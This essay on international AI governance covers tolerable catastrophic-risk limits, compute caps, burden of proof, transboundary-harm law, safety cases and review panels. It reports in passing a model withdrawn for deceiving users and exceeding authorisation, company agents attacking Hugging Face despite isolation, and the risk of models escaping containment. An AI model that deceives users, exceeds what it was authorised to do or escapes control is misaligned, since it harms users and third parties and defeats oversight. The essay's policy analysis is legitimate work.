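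If the theory is applied to states A and B with equal weights, their average probability is about 5%. The average of their values depends on how one compares them. If the system's benefit counts equally for both states, a catastrophe is 99 times as large as the benefit for A and 4 times as large for B. The average ratio is 51.5, which gives a limit of 1.9%, so the group would refuse a system that both members want to permit. If the whole distance between the best and worst outcomes counts equally, the limit is 10.5% and the group would permit the system. Under the theory, negotiators would average beliefs and values separately, but they would still have to decide how much each state's gains and losses should count.

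The same problem affects agreements to halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that governments could support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI, since it would also reduce the risks of unemployment, misuse and war. A coalition is easier to build when states can join for different reasons, but harder to hold together. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI, a state that had feared only loss of control would want to resume development, while one that had feared mass unemployment would not.

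Governments could agree in advance what would happen if their estimates of catastrophic risk changed. For example, states A and B could decide that an estimate above 1% would trigger a suspension and further negotiations. B might object to stopping at a risk it considers acceptable, but both states would learn about their disagreement before they had to make a decision about an actual system.

### What treaty proposals say about the limit

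Recent treaty proposals mostly avoid stating a tolerable probability of catastrophe. They limit the computing power developers can use for training and leave the remaining judgement to an institution.

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed compute thresholds for international oversight ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a factor of 10,000. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory may develop AI, and a few add another above which nobody may. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would have government AI safety institutes test any model above a compute threshold. States would have to pause the model's development if the institutes found an "unacceptable risk". Developers might also have to show that risks were below "quantified levels", which the proposal does not specify.

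The level of risk accepted could depend on which country's institute tests a model. The review notes that some tests require so much access to a model that perhaps only an institute in the developer's own country could carry them out, with others recognising its results. The home state's tolerance would then become the limit for everyone. A statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, has the same weakness. It calls for developers to show their own country's authorities that a system has "a low probability of harm", and for countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks. A cautious state could therefore end up accepting a more risk-tolerant state's idea of "low".

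#### A compute cap with a two-country veto

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several models available in 2025 had already exceeded, and requires approval for those above 10²². The authors argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable but do not say what chance would be acceptable. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

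Inspectors can check such a cap easily, but the risk it allows grows as methods improve. By one estimate, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. To keep the cap from loosening, the draft also bans some research on better methods.

The United States and China would run the agreement together. Lasting changes to the cap would need the consent of both, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run between the two thresholds. The more cautious of the two could therefore block new permissions. Other countries could join the discussions if invited, but would have no veto unless the two founders admitted them to the governing council. The proposal defends this arrangement as realistic, and it would let the agreement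 respond quickly to new dangers. But most of the people exposed to the risk would have no vote on how much of it to accept.

#### Who wins if the parties cannot agree

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, pays more attention to states with different beliefs. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a treaty capping compute. During the treaty's first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the conditions themselves, because Finke expects some of them to fear AI more than others and wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed unachievable, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose approval would be enough.

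He considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the answer, since they could weigh the dangers differently or be more cautious than the experts. He also considers narrower tests, such as whether skilled attackers can make a system produce harmful output. These would be easier to agree on, but he does not think any would be enough on its own.

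If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. This favours the bold state, which can refuse the extension and let the treaty expire. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues until both leading powers agree to lift it, which favours the cautious state. A requirement for unanimous consent can therefore favour either state, depending on what happens when the parties fail to agree.

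Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind an outsider suddenly becoming able to compete, and four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre. He would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically catch up. The right to leave might make a strict limit acceptable to a bold state at the start, but it would also mean that the limit protected a cautious state's people for only four months at a time.

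## Who should have to prove that the limit is met?

States negotiating a treaty can decide in advance what happens if a vote on an AI system fails. They also need a rule for cases where the evidence doesn't show whether a system is within the risk limit. The burden of proof determines whether the developer who wants to go ahead or the states that object will lose in those cases. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In English courts, someone suing for damages must show that their claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must make the court sure of the defendant's guilt.

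American drug law shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In 1960 a manufacturer applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, had no proof that the drug was harmful, but the law required the manufacturer to show that it was safe. She found the company's evidence inadequate and held the drug back. Within two years, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. If Kelsey had needed to prove danger, the drug would probably have gone on sale.

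### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the standard of proof is 95%. If the developer carries the burden, the certifier approves a system only when it is at least 95% confident that the system meets the limit. If objecting states carry the burden, the certifier refuses only when it is at least 95% confident that the system does not meet the limit. Who carries the burden therefore determines the outcome whenever the certifier's confidence that the system meets the limit is between 5% and 95%. A lower standard narrows this range, and at 50% the burden matters only when the certifier is exactly 50% confident.

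Present tests cannot confirm very small probabilities, so the certifier will often be unable to show either that an AI system meets a limit on catastrophic risk or that it exceeds it. The burden of proof can then matter more than the limit itself. Suppose experts can say only that a system's yearly risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the developer must prove safety, the system is stopped, because its risk could be ten times the limit. If the limit is 50 times stricter, at 1 in 50,000, but objectors must prove danger, the system goes ahead, because its risk could be half the limit.

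A weak standard of proof can also loosen a limit without anyone changing the number. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the developer only has to make the certifier 95% sure that the system meets it, there is still a 5% chance that it doesn't. If the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is at least 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the limit. The certifier would have to be about 99.9% sure to keep that possibility from adding more than 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk.

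### Three ways to allocate the burden

If a system of a new design completes ten test runs without a dangerous failure, the results are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, so the certifier knows very little about the system. The agreement determines what happens next.

| Who must prove what | What happens to the little-known system | Who has reason to pay for more tests |
|---|---|---|
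| The developer and its state must show safety | It stays off | The developer |
| Objecting states must show danger | It goes ahead | The objecting states |
| The developer must show safety only above a capability threshold | It goes ahead below the threshold and stays off above it | Objecting states below the threshold, the developer above it |

Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 show when the burden of proof matters. In August the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers intend. Nobody had shown that the run would be dangerous, so a rule that required proof of danger would have let it continue. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests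 found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That evidence could have stopped the release whether the rule required proof of safety or proof of danger.

Companies already commonly shift the burden of proof when a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing.

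A shifting burden of proof spares small developers from having to prove that harmless systems are safe. But someone still has to prove whether a system is above the threshold. When OpenAI found in August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended its stricter monitoring to the model without waiting to be certain. A treaty could likewise presume that a new frontier system is above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. Without that presumption, a developer could avoid the burden by testing too little.

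The rule also doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to set a threshold for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's persistence.

### What international law requires

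The precautionary principle, the best-known legal rule for acting under uncertainty, has weaker and stronger forms. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a weak form, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to restrict an AI system before anyone has proved it dangerous, but it does not require the developer to prove anything.

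The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 United Nations resolution, is much stronger. It says that people who propose a risky activity must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and that the activity should not proceed if its potential harms are not fully understood. Applying this standard to AI would stop almost every new frontier system. The resolution is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

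#### The articles on transboundary harm

The most relevant general rules come from the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles cover hazardous activities in one country that could cause significant harm in another, including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes catastrophic AI risk well. The articles still apply if a state fails to notice a danger that a properly informed observer would have seen.

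The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, require a state to authorise a hazardous activity before it starts, based on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. A major change to the activity needs new authorisation, so an AI model might need it again if its developer gave it new tools or much greater abilities. If the assessment finds a significant risk, the state must also notify and consult the countries likely to be affected, sending them the assessment and waiting up to six months for their replies.

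The countries then look for a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests". They weigh the risk, the available precautions and the activity's benefits to the home state against the potential harm to others. They also consider the standards the affected state applies to its own similar activities. If they cannot agree, the home state may still go ahead, provided it takes the others' interests into account. A draft commentary of June 2001 says that the affected states have no veto.

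Two states with different risk tolerances could follow all these steps and still disagree. The duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, meaning that a state must take proper care but does not guarantee the result. A state must take more care when the danger is greater, and it cannot defend itself by showing that it is equally careless at home. Britain tried a similar defence after the American Civil War, when the United States sought compensation for damage by the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship built in a British shipyard. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, but the arbitrators preferred a broader duty.

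It is uncertain how far the articles cover AI. They apply only to harm that follows from an activity's "physical consequences", not from an intervening policy decision. The draft commentary's example is a weapons stockpile, which counts because it might explode by accident, not because a government might use the weapons in a war. An AI system that escaped and shut down hospitals abroad might count by analogy with the explosion. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen is harder to classify, since the terrorist also had to choose to use the pathogen.

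The articles also lack the force of a treaty, although the basic duty to prevent serious harm abroad is part of general international law. The General Assembly took note of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. The commission's 2015 page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them.

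#### Who has to prove it in court

The June 2001 draft commentary would have placed "a greater degree of burden of proof" on the state where the activity takes place than on the states complaining about it. The International Court of Justice took a different approach in a 2010 case about a Uruguayan pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina. Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mill safe. The judges replied that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the two countries' river treaty, but that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

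In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate with Argentina before authorising a pulp mill, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The mill kept operating. Objecting states could win a similar procedural case about AI without stopping the system they feared, so a treaty meant to put the burden of proof on developers needs to do so explicitly.

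World Trade Organization rules on food and plant safety put more of the burden of proof on the cautious state. Under the SPS Agreement, the treaty in the Australian salmon dispute, a government that blocks imports generally needs sufficient scientific evidence. If there is too little evidence to assess the risk, the government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. It must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

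The exception applies only when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan's restrictions on American apples, which were meant to keep out a disease called fire blight. Japan argued that scientific uncertainty remained, but researchers had studied fire blight extensively, and the judges held that uncertainty alone was not enough. A new AI system would fit the exception much better. But cautious states would need access to the system to gather the evidence their provisional measure required, and that access would be hard to get if the model were secret.

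### Why developers might carry the burden

Developers hold most of the evidence. They know how they trained a system, which tests it failed and how their own staff have used it, while a foreign government may know only what the company has published. Developers also create the risk, choose how fast to proceed and can add safeguards, whereas people abroad can do little to protect themselves. The draft commentary on transboundary harm states that operators are expected to pay for prevention, and it describes prevention as preferable to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys. This reasoning applies especially to extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

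The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. Suppose a test has a 70% chance of giving a reassuring result and a 30% chance of revealing a serious problem. If objectors must prove danger, an untested system goes ahead, so running the test can only hurt the developer. If the developer must prove safety, an untested system stays off, and running the test gives the developer a 70% chance of approval. Developers might still hide bad results or repeat a test until the system passes, so they should have to register tests in advance and report every result.

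*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and his co-authors, proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by regulators. The evidence would cover what a system does, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it, as well as practices such as information security and emergency preparation. A developer that reported finding no problems would also have to show that its search would probably have found them.

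#### Safety cases

Other industries usually present such evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The setting matters because a model might be safe enough on an isolated computer but not on the open internet.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test but stops working as systems become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) shows a developer that can no longer rely on this argument. The company says it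 cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. It also acknowledges that isolation alone is not enough, after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case. But a safety case can become a formality. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft whose safety case had recently been completed exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the document had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

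OpenAI's guidelines include a precaution against that mistake. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, another employee looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run.

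These rules put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train the model, and they apply before the dangerous system exists. But the people with vetoes work for the company that would profit from the model. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time if their judgements were independent, and more often if they all trusted the same monitoring system or felt the same pressure to beat a rival. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

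#### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets a much higher standard. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

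Under this rule, a developer with excellent test results would still have to persuade most other scientists. Such agreement looks a long way off. In the large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, at least 38% put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus even on how to manage the risks of frontier systems. Scientists might also struggle to agree about superintelligence before it exists, because each new level of ability can bring unfamiliar behaviour.

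The requirement for public support adds something that a safety case cannot, because people might reject a risk that experts consider small, or reject a world run by machines even if it were safe. A poll quoted in the comments on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proved safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The statement does not specify whose support would count. If the Chinese public were in favour and the American public against, a worldwide vote and a rule requiring majorities in every country could give opposite results.

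### Objections

#### Safety may be impossible to prove

A developer can never rule out every danger, so a strict burden of proof could become a permanent ban. This objection is strongest when a treaty sets a very low limit on risk and a high standard of proof, because then no system could pass with present methods.

States could instead ask for proof in stages. A developer might first show only that a model cannot get out of an isolated laboratory, then use what it learns there to argue for limited internal use, and later for public release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Proof in stages reduces what the developer has to prove at the start, but a model could behave differently once it had more freedom, and the first escape might already be catastrophic.

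#### Delay also costs lives

Kelsey's refusal protected Americans, but refusing a good drug can kill people. In the 1970s, critics blamed American drug rules for keeping heart medicines called beta blockers from patients while European doctors were already prescribing them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because if delay also carries a serious risk, a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both action and delay.

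The harm caused by delay is a good reason to adjust the standard of proof, but a weaker reason to move the burden. By the break-even rule, the certifier should require 99% confidence that a system is safe if wrongly approving a harmful system would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one, and 75% if it would do only three times as much. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, since the developer can return with better evidence, though this doesn't help people who die in the meantime. A treaty could reduce the harm from delay by exempting narrow medical systems and giving every refusal an expiry date.

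#### Leading states could keep others out

States with advanced AI could approve their own systems first and then demand proof that is too expensive for poorer competitors to produce. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) addressed part of this problem by proposing that systems below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. But if the leaders' existing systems were exempt, a country that reached the threshold later would still face costs that the leaders had avoided.

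The articles on transboundary harm offer a useful remedy by requiring states to review activities that began before the rules applied, although states can give operators time to comply. An AI treaty could likewise require safety cases for existing systems, and the leaders could share tests and methods with late entrants. If they shared enough, late entrants might have an easier task than the leaders did. The leaders would still have reason to keep some methods secret, to protect their advantage and to keep attackers from learning about weaknesses.

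#### Rivals may never be convinced

A rival that decides whether a safety case is good enough can block the developer by asking for one more test. A treaty could give the developer the initial burden of proof, but require the rival to say which step in the argument fails and what evidence would fix it before the developer has to provide more. If the rival missed a deadline, someone else would decide the case.

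Review deadlines are risky if a missed deadline counts as approval. Under American law in 1960, a drug application took effect automatically if officials did not act within 60 days, so Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the Food and Drug Administration, had to keep asking for more data to delay it. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a developer could win approval by sending a small government more documents than it could review in time.

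States could also require each judge to apply the same standard to systems from its own country. A rival that rejected every American safety case would then have to stop its own developers too. This would restrain China and the United States, but not a state without advanced AI developers, which could reject every case with little harm to its own industry.

### Who judges, and what they may see

Most current proposals would leave the decision to the company or its home state. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), supports mandatory national regulation, which would make the American government the judge. National regulators have more authority than companies, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate actors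 to define risk thresholds. But a regulator in the home state answers to people who get much of the benefit and face only part of the danger.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own joint standards body by early 2027, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could make the companies' safety cases easier to compare and reduce the advantage a competitor gains by being careless. But it would not represent the people exposed to the risk, and the Chinese government and Chinese developers would have little reason to defer to a body founded by three American companies.

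Exposed states have the opposite interest from the developer's home state, but they could stop almost everything if each had a veto. An international panel might be the best compromise. A panel of seven could have two members from the home state, two from a rival and three from neutral countries. If the home state's members always voted yes and the rival's always voted no, approval by four votes would require two of the three neutral members, and approval by five would require all three. The voting rule would therefore be a second standard of proof, and negotiators should choose it as carefully as they choose the limit.

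A panel could also establish facts without making the final decision. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) allows any party to an unresolved dispute to demand an impartial fact-finding commission. Each side nominates a member, and a neutral person chairs. The parties must consider the commission's report in good faith but do not have to follow it. For AI, such a report could settle whether tests were adequate, though governments could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

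Secrecy limits what any outside judge could achieve. The transboundary harm articles allow a state to withhold information vital to national security or industrial secrets, although it must share as much as it can. Under a similar rule for AI, the exposed states could perhaps see a safety case's structure, its main assumptions and signed test results. A few vetted panel members could then examine the model at the developer's site.

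The burden of proof determines which side is disadvantaged by whatever remains secret. If the developer must prove safety, the panel can treat any claim it cannot check as unproven, so the home state must choose between secrecy and approval. If objectors must prove danger, the home state can make that impossible by withholding the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors. Because Albania controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, though Britain still bore the burden of proof. A treaty could let objecting states do the same when a developer refused access. Governments would probably still try to exempt military AI, and a burden of proof would have no effect on systems they never submitted for certification.
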